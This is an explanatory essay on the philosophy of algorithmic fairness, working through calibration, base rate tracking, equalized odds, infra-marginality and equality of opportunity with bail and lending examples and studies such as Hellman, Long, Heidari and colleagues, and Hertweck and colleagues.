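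Stewart, Eva and colleagues (2024), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds*, prove that every calibrated score satisfies base rate tracking, because calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate. The coin predictor in Hedden's example also satisfies base rate tracking, with an average score of 0.5 in both rooms, so the example does not rule this condition out. But base rate tracking still conflicts with equal error rates, because when base rates differ, only a perfect predictor satisfies both it and the two balance conditions.

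Base rate tracking can detect a problem that weak calibration misses. Suppose that in both group A and group B, people who score 0.9 have a 30% risk and people who score 0.2 have a 20% risk. Weak calibration is satisfied because each score corresponds to the same risk in both groups. But if 80% of A and 20% of B receive the higher score, the average scores are 0.76 and 0.34, while the base rates are 28% and 22%. The average scores differ by 42 percentage points, although the base rates differ by only 6. *Reevaluating COMPAS* (2023) finds that COMPAS satisfies weak calibration but deviates significantly from base rate tracking.

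Eva also thinks that a tool can be fair without being calibrated. In his example, which Hu discusses, an algorithm scores drivers' risk at 5% if they have good credit and 10% if they have bad credit. Among old drivers, the true risks are 2.5% and 5%. Among young drivers, the risk is 3.75% whatever their credit. Scores of 5% and 10% therefore mean different things for old and young drivers. But if the four groups are equally large, both age groups have an average risk of 3.75% and an average score of 7.5%, so base rate tracking holds. Eva considers the tool fair to both age groups because the errors offset each other. Hu replies that leniency toward old drivers with bad credit does little for an old driver with good credit. She also thinks it unfair to divide young drivers by credit, which does not predict their risk. Her first reply is hard to answer because the offsetting errors fall on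 different people.

Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, splits his condition into two requirements. The gap in scores must be no larger than the gap in base rates, and no smaller. He defends the second by saying that it would be manifestly unfair to predict that women reoffend about as often as men if women's base rate were much lower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that fairness sometimes requires ignoring real differences. For example, everyone at an airport has their bags scanned, although some passengers are more likely than others to be carrying something forbidden, and singling out the riskier ones might seem unfair.

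Eva could answer that the airport example concerns a decision, while his condition concerns scores. Scanning every bag does not imply that all passengers pose the same risk. But if fairness can require officials to disregard an accurate difference in scores, base rate tracking does not settle how they should treat people. How much the treatment burdens people probably matters too. Scanning everyone's bag delays each passenger slightly, whereas jailing low-risk women in order to treat them like men would be a serious wrong.

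### A calibrated lender who discriminates

A score can be calibrated within every racial group and still be used to discriminate. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel give the example of a lender who scores applicants only by where they live. Suppose that applicants with good credit histories default 5% of the time and those with bad histories 55% of the time, whatever their group. In the North of the city, 90% of applicants from each group have good histories, so 10% default. In the South, only half of each group do, so 30% default. The lender ignores the histories, scores everyone in the North at 10% and everyone in the South at 30%, and refuses anyone scored above 20%.

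These scores are calibrated for both groups, because 30% of the people scored 30% default in each, and likewise for 10%. But suppose that 800 of the 1,000 applicants from group A live in the South, compared with 200 of the 1,000 from group B. The lender's choice of information then makes a large difference to A and almost none to B:

| Loans approved | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring by neighbourhood | 200 | 800 |
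| Scoring by credit history | 580 | 820 |

A lender who wanted to exclude group A could choose the neighbourhood scores for that purpose. Scores based on credit history would also be calibrated, so calibration gives no reason to prefer them to the neighbourhood scores. Base rate tracking gives no reason either, since every calibrated score satisfies it. The abstract of a talk by Goel, posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*, describes calibration as generally desirable but says it "provides little guarantee that decisions are equitable".

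Hedden agrees that calibration is probably not sufficient. He suggests that fairness may also restrict a model's inner workings, for instance by forbidding the use of group membership or its proxies. Neighbourhood looks like such a proxy, but credit history is also correlated with group in this example, since 58% of A and 82% of B have good histories. Banning every correlated feature would therefore exclude the information that helps group A most. A better explanation of the wrong is that the lender ignored information it could easily have used, and so refused 400 people with good histories in A, compared with 100 in B.

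The lender's error rates do show a problem. It refuses 76% of the applicants in group A who would have repaid, compared with 16% in group B. Using credit histories would reduce those figures to 26% and 9%, a much smaller but still large gap.

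## Is it unfair when errors fall more heavily on one group?

In the running example, a person in group A who would not be arrested again is four times as likely as his counterpart in group B to be jailed needlessly. He is asking why the mistakes fall so heavily on people like him, and pointing out that flags are equally reliable in both groups, or that the scores are calibrated, doesn't answer his complaint.

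Writers who take this complaint seriously disagree about what the wrong is. Some think the court may care too little about the defendant. Others think the wrong lies in the evidence the court has about him, or in the injustice that produced that evidence.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

Hellman starts from the idea that any threshold reflects a judgment about how bad each kind of error is. Airport security may search almost everyone, because a needless search does little harm and missing a terrorist can lead to deaths. Criminal courts instead try harder to avoid punishing the innocent, following William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In her view, one can express such a rule either as the confidence an official needs before acting or as an acceptable ratio between the two errors. A jury that convicted white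 defendants only beyond reasonable doubt, but black defendants whenever guilt was more likely than not, would plainly discriminate. She argues that applying Blackstone's ratio only to white defendants would discriminate in the same way.

Hellman's formal definition divides the false positive rate by the false negative rate, although she sometimes speaks of the numbers of errors. In the running example, the ratio of the numbers is the same in both groups, but the ratio of the rates is 0.375 in A and 0.094 in B. In ProPublica's figures for COMPAS, the ratio of the rates is about 1.6 for black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. Hellman says that courts should not "treat blacks like terrorists and whites like Englishmen", and that COMPAS at least appeared to do so.

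Babic and Johnson King (2023) hold in *Algorithmic fairness and resentment* that fairness depends on how much a decision-maker cares about people from different groups, not on the outcomes each group receives. They draw on the philosopher P. F. Strawson, who understood resentment as a response to people who do not show us the goodwill we demand of them. If a court cares less about needless detention when the detainee belongs to group A, it will apply a lower risk threshold for detaining people from that group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King treat unequal ratios of false positives to false negatives as prima facie evidence of unfairness.

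### One threshold, unequal error rates

The trouble with this evidence is that a court can apply the same threshold to everyone and still produce very different error rates. Suppose again that the court knows only the length of each defendant's criminal record, and flags everyone whose risk is at least 50%. This table covers only the people who would have no new arrest:

| Record | Risk of a new arrest | Group A | Group B | Flagged? |
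|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 75 | 30 | Yes |
| Short | 40% | 300 | 120 | No |
| None | 0% | 125 | 650 | No |
| Total | | 500 | 800 | |

The false positive rates are 15% for group A and 3.75% for group B, as before, but the court treats people with the same record identically. Group B has the lower rate mainly because 650 of its 800 people have no record and were never at risk of being flagged, compared with only 125 of the 500 people in A. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. The court's standard is visible in how it treats people close to the threshold, but an error rate also counts people far from it.

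A group's error rate can change even when the court treats nobody differently. If police brought in another 1,000 people from B with no record and no risk, the court would release them all, and B's false positive rate would fall to 1.7%. Hellman acknowledges this limit on her own measure. A court with a fixed standard would produce a very different ratio of errors if police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street.

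In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Robert Long (2020) concludes that equal false positive rates are not a measure of fairness. He considers a complaint like the one above from a character called Filbert, and replies that Filbert has no reason to prefer belonging to the other group. In the running example, a man in A with a long record would also have gone to jail in B. The 15% figure describes the mix of people in his group. Given his record, his own chance of being flagged was 100% in either group.

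Equalizing the rates would also require a double standard. The court could raise B's false positive rate to 15% by jailing 150 of the 200 people in B with short records, while releasing everyone in A with the same record and risk. Or it could lower A's rate to 3.75% by releasing about 281 of the 375 people in A with long records, while jailing everyone in B with a long record. Either policy looks much like the jury that needs less evidence to convict defendants of one race.

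This is a strong objection to inferring unequal concern from unequal error rates, but using a single threshold does not prove equal concern either. The lender in the previous section used one threshold for everyone, yet a lender that cared equally about both groups would not have ignored their credit histories. Babic and Johnson King's idea of relative concern is therefore more plausible than any test based only on thresholds.

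### When the base rates have an unjust history

Hellman still sees an unequal error ratio as a reason to check the data for bias, and Fleisher similarly treats fairness criteria as evidence (*Fairness Criteria as Evidence*).

Accurate data can raise a different problem. Suppose prisoners who were abused as children are more likely to reoffend. A parole board that counts the abuse against them makes no factual mistake, but it uses a wrong done to them as a reason to treat them worse. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. She suspects a tool does something similar when it treats leaving school early as a sign of risk, if black defendants left early because their schools were worse.

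This complaint is serious, but it applies to correct predictions as well as errors. A man who suffered abuse and *will* reoffend can also object that the board is holding the abuse against him. Auditors concerned about compounding injustice should look at which features raise the scores and how people came to have them, because a gap in false positive rates is a rather indirect sign of such injustice.

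The legal scholar Aziz Huq objects that counting errors among defendants leaves out everyone else the policy affects. Much violent crime occurs within racial groups, so if a court wrongly releases a black defendant, any victims are likely to be black too. Huq would ask whether the policy does the minority as a whole more harm than good. This is a good question for a city deciding whether to use a tool, but greater safety for a man's neighbours does not justify exposing him to a greater risk of needless jail than someone in another group.

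### People who cannot show that they are low-risk

Long's reply to Filbert takes the evidence as given. The philosopher David Gray Grant thinks the evidence itself can put some people at an unfair disadvantage, which he calls "evidentiary unfairness". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that disadvantaged people often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes. For example, living in a poor neighbourhood predicts both reoffending and default, so a poor person who would do neither has trouble showing that he differs from his neighbours.

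In the lender's city, this can happen without anyone behaving badly. Suppose no credit histories exist, so the lender has to judge people by neighbourhood. Each group still contains careful borrowers, with a 5% risk of default, and careless ones, with a 55% risk. The lender refuses everyone in the South, where 400 of group A's 580 careful borrowers live, but only 100 of group B's 820. It therefore refuses 69% of the careful borrowers in A and 12% of those in B, even though it uses the best information available and the same threshold for everybody.

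Grant defends a revised version of equalized odds that fits this complaint. It compares people by whether they really qualify for favourable treatment at the time of the decision, not by what happens to them afterwards. A defendant whose true risk is 80% is not wrongly flagged just because he happens to stay out of trouble. The revision also handles Hedden's coin example. Each coin is labelled with its true chance of landing heads, so by this standard the predictor classifies every coin correctly.

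Whether the court that relies on criminal records passes depends on how much risk varies among people with similar records. If each person with a long record has an 80% risk, the court makes no errors in Grant's sense, and infra-marginality is no longer a problem for his view. But the 80% might be an average, with four-fifths of these people at 95% and the rest at 20%. The court would then be jailing people whose risk is low but who have no way to prove it, and more of them might belong to A.

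This seems the best interpretation of the group A defendant's complaint, because it identifies something he lacks that an equally safe person in group B may have. It is also much harder to check, because an auditor can count later arrests but nobody can observe a defendant's true risk. We therefore can't conclude from a gap in the ordinary error rates that this kind of unfairness has occurred.

### Tools that work worse for people already wronged

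According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosophers Seth Lazar and Jake Stone consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group than for an advantaged one and its developers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for the advantaged group. They think people who endorse such a model reinforce existing injustice, especially if past wrongs are the reason it works badly.

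The tool in the running example is wrong about 275 of the 1,000 people in A and 110 of the 1,000 in B. Some of this gap is hard to avoid, because outcomes in A are more evenly split. Someone who predicted no new arrests for anyone would be wrong about half of A and a fifth of B. Lazar and Stone's condition about improvement is therefore important. If no available information would help, they would not consider the model unfair, even though its errors fall more heavily on A.

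A tool can sometimes make better predictions by taking race into account. Hellman gives the example of unstable housing, which might predict reoffending better among white defendants than among black ones. A tool that ignores race has to give housing the same weight for everyone, but one that uses race could count it only for white defendants, which would make its predictions about both groups more accurate. She argues that American law allows more use of race in this way than developers tend to assume.

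Lazar and Stone's reasons for thinking unequal accuracy unfair depend on a group's actual history. They do not claim that it is unfair in every logically possible world, so Hedden's rooms are not a counterexample to their view. Their view is somewhat vague, because it requires a judgment about how much accuracy for B a developer may reasonably sacrifice, and people will disagree about that.

### How people judge unequal performance

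Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, studied whether people want a model to perform equally well for every group. They described a hospital system that detects cancer in patients of two races, called simply A and B. Participants learned how accurate a model was when developers trained it on each race separately, and how much training data there was for each. In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B, and there was three times as much data for A. Participants then rated three possible final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair):

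| Final system | Accuracy for Race A | Accuracy for Race B |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the better group | 88% | 88% |
| Matches the average | 83% | 83% |
| Keeps the difference | 88% | 78% |

The researchers combined seven versions of the accuracy information with four versions of the data information to make 28 questions. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 85 finished it and passed the checks for attention and consistency.

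When the separate models were equally accurate, participants preferred the systems that treated the races equally. When the models differed by ten percentage points, participants gave the highest average rating to the system that kept the difference. It scored significantly higher than the system that matched the average, but its lead over the system that matched the better group was less certain. That lead is surprising because matching the better group would help one race without harming the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants used the original accuracies as a reference point.

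The apparent cause of the difference also affected participants' ratings. When Race A had more data and better results, the three systems' ratings did not differ significantly. When Race A had more data but worse results, the system that kept the difference received significantly higher ratings in three of four comparisons. A shortage of data could not explain the worse results, so participants may have concluded that cancer was harder to detect in Race A.

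These results fit the view that the reason for a disparity affects whether it is fair, but we can't learn much from them about the complaint of the defendant in group A. Participants saw overall accuracy, not base rates or false positive rates, and learned nothing about past injustice. They were mostly young people with some technical background, recruited through university mailing lists, dormitories, and data science groups on LinkedIn. The statistical tests also assumed independent sets of ratings, although the same people rated all three systems.

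### When an error costs one group more

Long rejects equal false positive rates, but he thinks courts may sometimes use different thresholds for different groups. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that fairness requires giving equal weight to the risk and harm of errors for each group. If a needless detention does more harm to people in one group, the court should set a different threshold for them.

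The usual formula for a threshold shows how this works. If a defendant's risk of a new arrest is *p*, the expected cost of releasing him is *p* times the cost of a mistaken release. The expected cost of detaining him is (1 − *p*) times the cost of a needless detention. Detaining him is better only if his risk is above the point at which these costs are equal:

threshold = cost of needless detention ÷ (cost of needless detention + cost of mistaken release)

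If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a needless detention is ten times as bad as the other error, following Blackstone's maxim, it is 91%. The two errors might instead be equally bad when the defendant is from B, while jail does twice as much harm to people in A, perhaps because they are more likely to lose their jobs. The threshold for A would then rise to 67%. In the running example, nobody's risk lies between 50% and 67%, so the fourfold disparity would remain. If jail did five times as much harm to people in A, the threshold would be 83%, and the court would release everyone in the group. The adjustment is not meant to equalize error rates, so it can narrow the gap between them, leave it unchanged or reverse it.

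Separate thresholds differ from the jury's two standards of proof because the jury gives less weight to the same harm when the defendant is black, whereas Long's court gives equal weight to harms of different sizes. This is a good defence of separate thresholds if the harms differ by group, but they usually vary within groups too. A wealthy defendant in A may lose little in jail, while a poor one in B may lose his home. If the court can find out how much detention would harm each person, it doesn't need to use race as a rough substitute.

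### Detention or help

Which group has the stronger complaint about a tool's errors can depend on what happens to the people it flags. In *Bias In, Bias Out* (2019), the law professor Sandra Mayson argues that officials should respond to risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. If a COMPAS flag had led to housing or drug treatment, white defendants who needed help would have had the stronger complaint, because the tool missed a larger share of them than of Black defendants who needed help.

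That reversal holds only if the help is a real benefit. A programme that sends people back to jail for missing appointments is partly a punishment, and people the tool flagged needlessly could still object to it.

*Group Fairness in Prediction-Based Decision Making* (Baumann and Heitz, 2022) offers a general procedure for such cases. One identifies the benefit or harm at stake, and then what gives a person a moral claim to receive or avoid it. People with equal claims should have the same expected benefit, whichever group they belong to. If the harm is detention, and everyone who would not be arrested again has an equal claim to avoid it, false positive rates should be equal across groups. If the benefit is a support programme, and everyone who would otherwise be arrested again has an equal claim to it, false negative rates should be equal.

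The disagreement with Long is about what a defendant's claim to freedom depends on. The procedure yields equal false positive rates only if the claim depends on what the defendant would go on to do, which no court can know in advance. If it depends instead on the risk that the available evidence supports, a single threshold already treats people with equal claims equally. Someone has to defend one of these views before the procedure can be used to choose a measure.

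Mayson adds that some kinds of risk may be impossible to measure without racial distortion, and that such risks cannot justify state coercion. An algorithm could still be useful for finding people to support. But support is not always an adequate substitute for coercion. A judge with good evidence that a defendant will attack a witness still has to decide whether to detain him, and how sure to be before doing so.

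## Which differences between groups may a fair decision reflect?

When base rates differ, calibration, predictive parity and equalized odds all allow a court to flag a larger share of group A than of group B, but statistical parity doesn't. Choosing between them requires a view about which differences between groups may affect how people fare. Political philosophers discuss this question as equality of opportunity, the ideal that people's prospects should depend on what they may be held accountable for and not on circumstances such as birth. They mostly have jobs, university places and loans in mind, so in this section a positive decision is one that people want.

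### Three ideals

Formal equality of opportunity requires employers to open positions to everyone and to judge applicants only on relevant qualifications. It rules out nepotism and hiring by race. Heidari, Loi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, equate it with removing protected attributes from the data. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, think it demands more, because a test that doesn't use group membership can still measure one group's abilities inaccurately. For example, SAT scores overstate the college potential of students who can afford a lot of preparation and understate the potential of those who cannot.

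Even a perfectly accurate test would not correct for unequal chances to develop the abilities it measures. The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated this with a society in which any child may compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Arif Khan and colleagues call this the "before" problem. There is also an "after" problem, because winners gain experience that helps them win again. The two combine in what the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls "discrimination laundering". The law bars employers from discriminating in on-the-job training but lets them prefer people with skills that only such training provides.

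John Rawls's ideal of fair equality of opportunity addresses the "before" problem. It holds that people with the same talent and the same willingness to use it should have the same prospects, wherever in society they start. According to *RAWLSNET* (Liu, Shafi and colleagues, 2021), Rawls lets talent make a difference because everyone benefits when people have an incentive to develop their abilities. He does not hold that talented people deserve more.

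Luck egalitarians go further and hold that only people's responsible choices justify inequality, because people choose neither their talents nor their parents. Heidari and colleagues also list a libertarian version of equality of opportunity, under which a firm may use any data it has legitimately obtained, including race. Arif Khan and colleagues reply that this view equalizes nothing and so is not equality of opportunity.

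Rawls's principle mainly concerns what happens before anyone applies for a job. Suppose that, among equally talented and ambitious people, 80% of those from rich families and 40% of those from poor families attend a prestigious college. If 75% of its graduates and 25% of everyone else get good jobs, the chance of a good job is 65% for the rich and 45% for the poor. The college could close this gap by admitting both groups at the same rate, and no employer would have to hire anyone less qualified. Liu and colleagues built RAWLSNET to calculate such changes. In their own example, family background also influences hiring directly, so the college would have to favour talented poor applicants to make up for it.

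### Effort and rank

Economists have turned these ideals into formulas. They divide the influences on a person's life into circumstance, *c*, and effort, *e*. "Effort" here covers everything for which people may be held accountable, which can include talent. Let F(u | c, e) be the distribution of utility (how well people fare) among those with circumstance *c* and effort *e*. In the version that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian, a policy provides equal opportunity if, for any two circumstances *c* and *c′* and every level of effort,

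F(u | c, e) = F(u | c′, e)

The luck-egalitarian version, which comes from the economist John Roemer, replaces the level of effort with π, a person's rank in the effort distribution of their own group:

F(u | c, π) = F(u | c′, π)

Roemer's reason is that circumstances also affect effort. If girls get less encouragement at school, the whole distribution of effort among women may be lower. He regards that distribution as a fact about the group, for which no individual member is accountable.

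Heidari and colleagues illustrate the difference with four job applicants, counting years of education as effort and gender as circumstance.

| Applicant | Gender | Years of education | Rank within gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Woman | 5 | 1st |
| Anna | Woman | 3 | 2nd |
| Ben | Man | 7 | 1st |
| Bob | Man | 5 | 2nd |

Under the Rawlsian version, Alice and Bob have the same prospects because both have five years of education. Under the luck-egalitarian version, Alice has the same prospects as Ben, and Anna the same as Bob. Bob may therefore get a worse job than Alice even though they have the same amount of education.

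Bob has some grounds for complaint. If Ben withdrew his application, Bob would become the highest-ranked man and would be owed the same prospects as Alice, though nothing about Bob had changed. This is less of a problem in large groups, where one person hardly affects anyone's rank. But ranking also assumes that the *entire* difference between men and women is due to circumstance. If men studied longer partly because of choices they are accountable for, ranking corrects too much.

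The Rawlsian version can correct too little because it assumes that circumstances have not affected effort. That assumption is doubtful when effort is measured by years of education. If schools discouraged Alice, her five years of education may show more talent and ambition than Bob's five, so treating the two as equals would not satisfy Rawls.

### From desert to a measure

Heidari and colleagues use these definitions to work out what someone assumes when they choose a group measure. They give each person two numbers, what the person deserves (*d*) and what the person gets from the model (*a*). The difference, *a* − *d*, is the person's advantage, which is positive if they get more than they deserve and negative if they get less. Equal opportunity requires that, among people who deserve the same, each level of advantage be equally common in every group.

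Different choices of *d* and *a* lead to different measures:

| Measure | What a person deserves | What a person gets | Version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | The actual outcome | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Statistical parity | The same for everyone (1) | The prediction | Rawlsian |
| Accuracy parity | The same for everyone (0) | 1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right | Rawlsian |
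| Predictive value parity | The prediction | The actual outcome | Luck-egalitarian |

For example, a lender might approve everyone it predicts will repay. Repaying and getting a loan each count as 1, and defaulting and being refused each count as 0. Under equalized odds, people who would repay deserve 1, so they have an advantage of 0 if they get a loan and −1 if they don't. People who would default deserve 0, so they have an advantage of 1 if they get a loan and 0 if they don't. Equal opportunity requires the two error rates, the share of repayers refused and the share of defaulters approved, to be the same for each group.

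Under statistical parity, everyone deserves 1. An approved applicant has an advantage of 0, and a refused applicant has an advantage of −1. Since everyone deserves the same, there is only one comparison to make, and the lender must refuse the same share of each group.

Under accuracy parity, everyone deserves 0 and has an advantage of 1 if the prediction about them is wrong, so mistakes must be equally common in each group. This measure of advantage is hard to defend because, as Heidari and colleagues point out, it treats a loan given by mistake like one refused by mistake, although the first may help the applicant and the second harms them.

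Predictive value parity extends predictive parity to people who receive a negative prediction. Under this definition, applicants deserve the predicted outcome and get the actual one. Among approved applicants, those who repay have an advantage of 0 and those who default have −1. Among refused applicants, those who would have repaid have 1 and the rest have 0. These advantages must be equally common across groups, so each prediction must be right equally often in every group.

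Because desert now depends on the model, Heidari and colleagues use the luck-egalitarian version, with the two predictions as the only ranks. This is not really what Roemer proposed, which was to compare people at the same rank within their groups. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 30% of another, Roemer would compare the median applicant in the first group, who is approved, with the median applicant in the second, who is refused. Predictive value parity compares approved applicants in one group with approved applicants in the other, whatever share of their group they make up, so it leaves out the adjustment that ranks were introduced for.

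Heidari and colleagues offer two cases for the odd idea that people deserve what a model predicts. In the first, the law punishes equally drunk drivers alike even if only one of them crashes, since the crash is partly bad luck. In the second, an online course has an oral exam, and students who fail must wait a year to retake it. A model predicts from their study habits whether they will pass. Students are accountable for those habits, and passing is the benefit, so a prediction of "pass" should be equally reliable for every group. This reasoning fits the exam well but fits bail badly, because a court decides whether a defendant is freed or detained, not whether they are later arrested.

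Heidari and colleagues conclude that the impossibility theorems reflect conflicting beliefs about desert. They argue that usually at most one of these beliefs is acceptable in a given setting, so there is often no moral reason to want both equalized odds and predictive value parity. This is a good reply to someone who bases both measures on desert. But a court might want predictive value parity because judges need to know how far to trust a flag, and equalized odds because defendants deserve equal error rates. Only the second reason concerns desert, so the court still faces a conflict between the two measures.

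Arif Khan and colleagues object that replacing moral reasoning with proofs hides the moral views that people need to discuss. The equivalences hold even if the assumptions are implausible. They show what a defender of each measure could believe, but not whether anyone should believe it.

### An experiment with crime predictions

Heidari and colleagues also propose their own measure, the average utility of the worst-off group. They tested it on data about 1,994 American communities, each described by 101 features such as average income and the number of police officers. They used linear regression to predict the rate of violent crime, rescaled from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest). Communities where more than half of the residents were African American, Hispanic or Asian formed the protected group.

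They invented a utility formula for each group, where *y* is a community's actual safety and *ŷ* its predicted safety:

- Mostly white: 1 + 0.5*ŷy* − 0.5*ŷ*
- Mostly non-white: 1 + 3*ŷy* + 2*ŷ* − *y*

Heidari and colleagues compared two models. The first maximized the average utility of the worse-off group while keeping the prediction error below a limit. The second used an existing method for equalizing errors across groups. As they loosened the limit, the second model quickly removed the differences in over- and underprediction, but it did very badly on the worse-off group's utility. The first model raised that utility while the differences in errors grew. The researchers conclude that the wrong fairness measure can be "devastating" for a disadvantaged group.

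Their formulas don't support that conclusion about minority communities. If a community's actual safety is 0.5 and the prediction is correct, its utility is 0.875 if it is mostly white and 2.25 if it is not. With accurate predictions, mostly white communities always score at most 1 and all others at least 1, so the mostly white communities count as worse off. The experiment does illustrate that equal errors and high welfare don't always occur together, but which group gains depends entirely on the invented utilities.

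### Does "equality of opportunity" earn its name?

In 2016, the computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro named a weaker version of equalized odds "equality of opportunity". It requires that, among people who have the good outcome, the same share of each group receive the positive decision. For a lender, applicants who would repay must have the same chance of a loan whichever group they belong to. The error rate among applicants who would default may differ between groups.

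According to Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, a lender who adopts this measure assumes that a loan is worth the same to everyone and that only people who would repay can have a claim to one. The lender also assumes that the groups' chances should be equalized even if doing so makes both groups worse off. Each assumption can be disputed. For example, a loan might either help or ruin someone who cannot repay it.

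The measure doesn't capture Rawls's ideal. Suppose that in the warrior society 50 of the 100 warriors' children fight well enough to join the army, but only 9 of the 900 other children do. An army that picks exactly those 59 accepts every qualified child in both groups, so it satisfies the measure. Yet a warrior's child has a 50% chance of joining, compared with 1% for any other child.

The measure is closer to formal equality of opportunity, since both take people's qualifications as they are at the time of the decision. But a lottery would satisfy the measure, as it does equalized odds, whereas formal equality of opportunity forbids choosing people without regard to their qualifications. Conversely, an employer who applies one standard to everyone can fail the measure because of infra-marginality. The name therefore suggests more than the measure guarantees, and "equal acceptance of the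 qualified" would be more accurate.

Arif Khan and colleagues explain how computer scientists came to connect such measures with Rawls. By the time a model makes a decision, it is too late to give anyone a better childhood, so researchers reinterpret Rawls's principle as a demand to judge people on talent and motivation, and to ignore qualifications that reflect unequal chances to develop them. They also assume that talent and motivation are equally common in every group, which implies that each group should succeed equally often, as statistical parity requires. The argument supports equalized odds only if the outcome depends on talent and motivation alone, which is plainly not the case in the warrior society.

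### Are the groups equal underneath?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares statistical parity to disparate impact, the American legal doctrine under which an employer can be liable for a neutral-looking policy that burdens one group disproportionately. Under federal guidelines from 1978, a hiring rate below four-fifths of another group's is a warning sign of disparate impact. An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give such cases low priority, which has weakened government enforcement. Workers can still bring these claims themselves, because an executive order cannot repeal the statute that allows them.

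Moral arguments for parity often start from doubts about the data. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits a decision-maker would like to use from the measurements used in their place. A college might care about grit, for example, but have only questionnaire answers about it. They describe two worldviews. In the first, "what you see is what you get", the measurements are accurate, so measured differences between groups are real. In the second, "we're all equal", the groups have essentially the same traits, and any measured difference comes from biased measurement or from causes the decision-maker should ignore.

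Suppose 100 people from each of two groups, A and B, apply to a college, and 40 in each group are able enough to do well there. All 40 in group B pass the entrance test, but only 20 of the 40 in group A do, and the other 20 score just below the pass mark. Admitting everyone who passes would be unfair to A. Taking the top 40 from each group would correct this, as long as the test still ranks applicants correctly by ability within A.

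Now suppose the test is accurate and only 20 people in A are able. If the college gives 30 of its 60 places to each group, it admits 10 people from A who will struggle and turns away 10 from B who would have done well. Friedler and colleagues call such a result discriminatory towards the group that performs better.

They prove a general version of the first case. They measure discrimination as the distortion of distances between groups divided by the distortion of distances within groups, over the whole process from people's real traits to the final decisions. If the groups' real traits differ by at most ε and the decisions they receive differ by at most ε′, this ratio is at most max(ε, ε′)/δ, where δ is a small constant that represents noise within groups. So when the groups' real traits are equal, giving them similar decisions keeps discrimination low.

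The test scores look the same in both cases. An admissions office can look for other evidence, such as whether students from A get better college grades than would be expected from their scores, although the grades may be biased too. The office could ignore a real difference by assuming that all groups are equal, or mistake a defect of the test for a fact about people by trusting the scores.

### Equal at birth, unequal later

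Friedler and colleagues use "we're all equal" for both the belief that groups are equal now and the belief that one should treat them as equal because any difference is beyond their control. They see no need to separate the two, since the mathematics is the same. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) reply in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* that the moral reasons are different. They distinguish the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the measurements of those abilities. "Life's bias" affects how potential develops into ability, and measurement bias affects how ability is measured.

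In an example from Reuben Binns, women's records show them repaying loans less often than men. Lenders may be letting men pay late without recording it, in which case women are just as good at repaying and the records are misleading. Or women may more often be single parents, which makes repaying harder. The records are then accurate, but the difference may still be unjust.

This suggests a rule, which Hertweck and colleagues construct to test. Under this rule, a decision-maker should use statistical parity if and only if the groups have the same innate potential and the measured difference comes from measurement bias or from *unjust* life's bias. In both cases, the reason is that people should not bear disadvantages for which they are not responsible.

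The word "unjust" matters because some influences on people's abilities may be innocent. Some philosophers think that parents who read bedtime stories to their children do no injustice to other children, even if the stories raise IQ and the habit is more common in some cultures. Luck egalitarians disagree, because children don't choose their parents. Even if groups with equal potential differ because of their members' free choices, something probably caused one group to make a certain choice more often, and its members are not responsible for that cause. Anyone applying the rule therefore needs a theory of justice as well as data.

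Hertweck and colleagues then argue that the rule sometimes requires equal treatment rates when it shouldn't and sometimes fails to require them when it should. Their first counterexample is a painful congenital disorder that shortens lives. Babies in the green group are at higher risk than those in the orange group only because discrimination forced many of their mothers to live near polluting factories. A treatment during pregnancy prevents the disorder but gives the child monthly migraines, and a perfect test identifies which babies need it. The rule requires doctors to treat equal shares of both groups. But any departure from the test's results would leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy one migraines, and nobody would benefit.

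This example refutes the rule as a universal claim, but it differs from most disputes about parity. Nobody without the disorder wants the treatment, and there is enough for everyone who needs it. Jobs and university places are scarce, and most people who miss out wanted one. Hertweck and colleagues reply that many goods are not good for everyone; for example, a student may be worse off at a university that is too demanding. That is true, but a rejected applicant would usually prefer what someone else received, and no patient in their example would.

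In the second counterexample, drones search for people after a flood. Most orange residents live in a crowded city and most green residents live in sparse suburbs, because of a mild and innocent preference for living near their own group. Sending drones where they will save the most lives makes an orange resident perhaps ten times as likely to survive as a green one. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness calls for equal chances of rescue here, although no injustice led the groups to live apart. They think the rescuers should balance this against the number of lives saved.

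The intuition is strong, but it is probably not about groups. Suppose that 800 orange and 200 green people live in the city, 200 orange and 800 green people live in the suburbs, and the drones can save 200 people in the city. Rescuing 100 orange and 100 green city residents would achieve statistical parity, with 10% of each group saved, but would abandon everyone in the suburbs. Orange and green suburban residents could equally complain that they had no chance of rescue because of where they live.

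### Past injustice and lasting patterns

Two other arguments concern how a decision affects a world that is already unjust. Hellman bases her objection to compounding injustice, described in the previous section, on a general duty: anyone who deals with victims of injustice has a moral reason not to prolong that injustice or extend it into another area of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks other reasons can outweigh this one.

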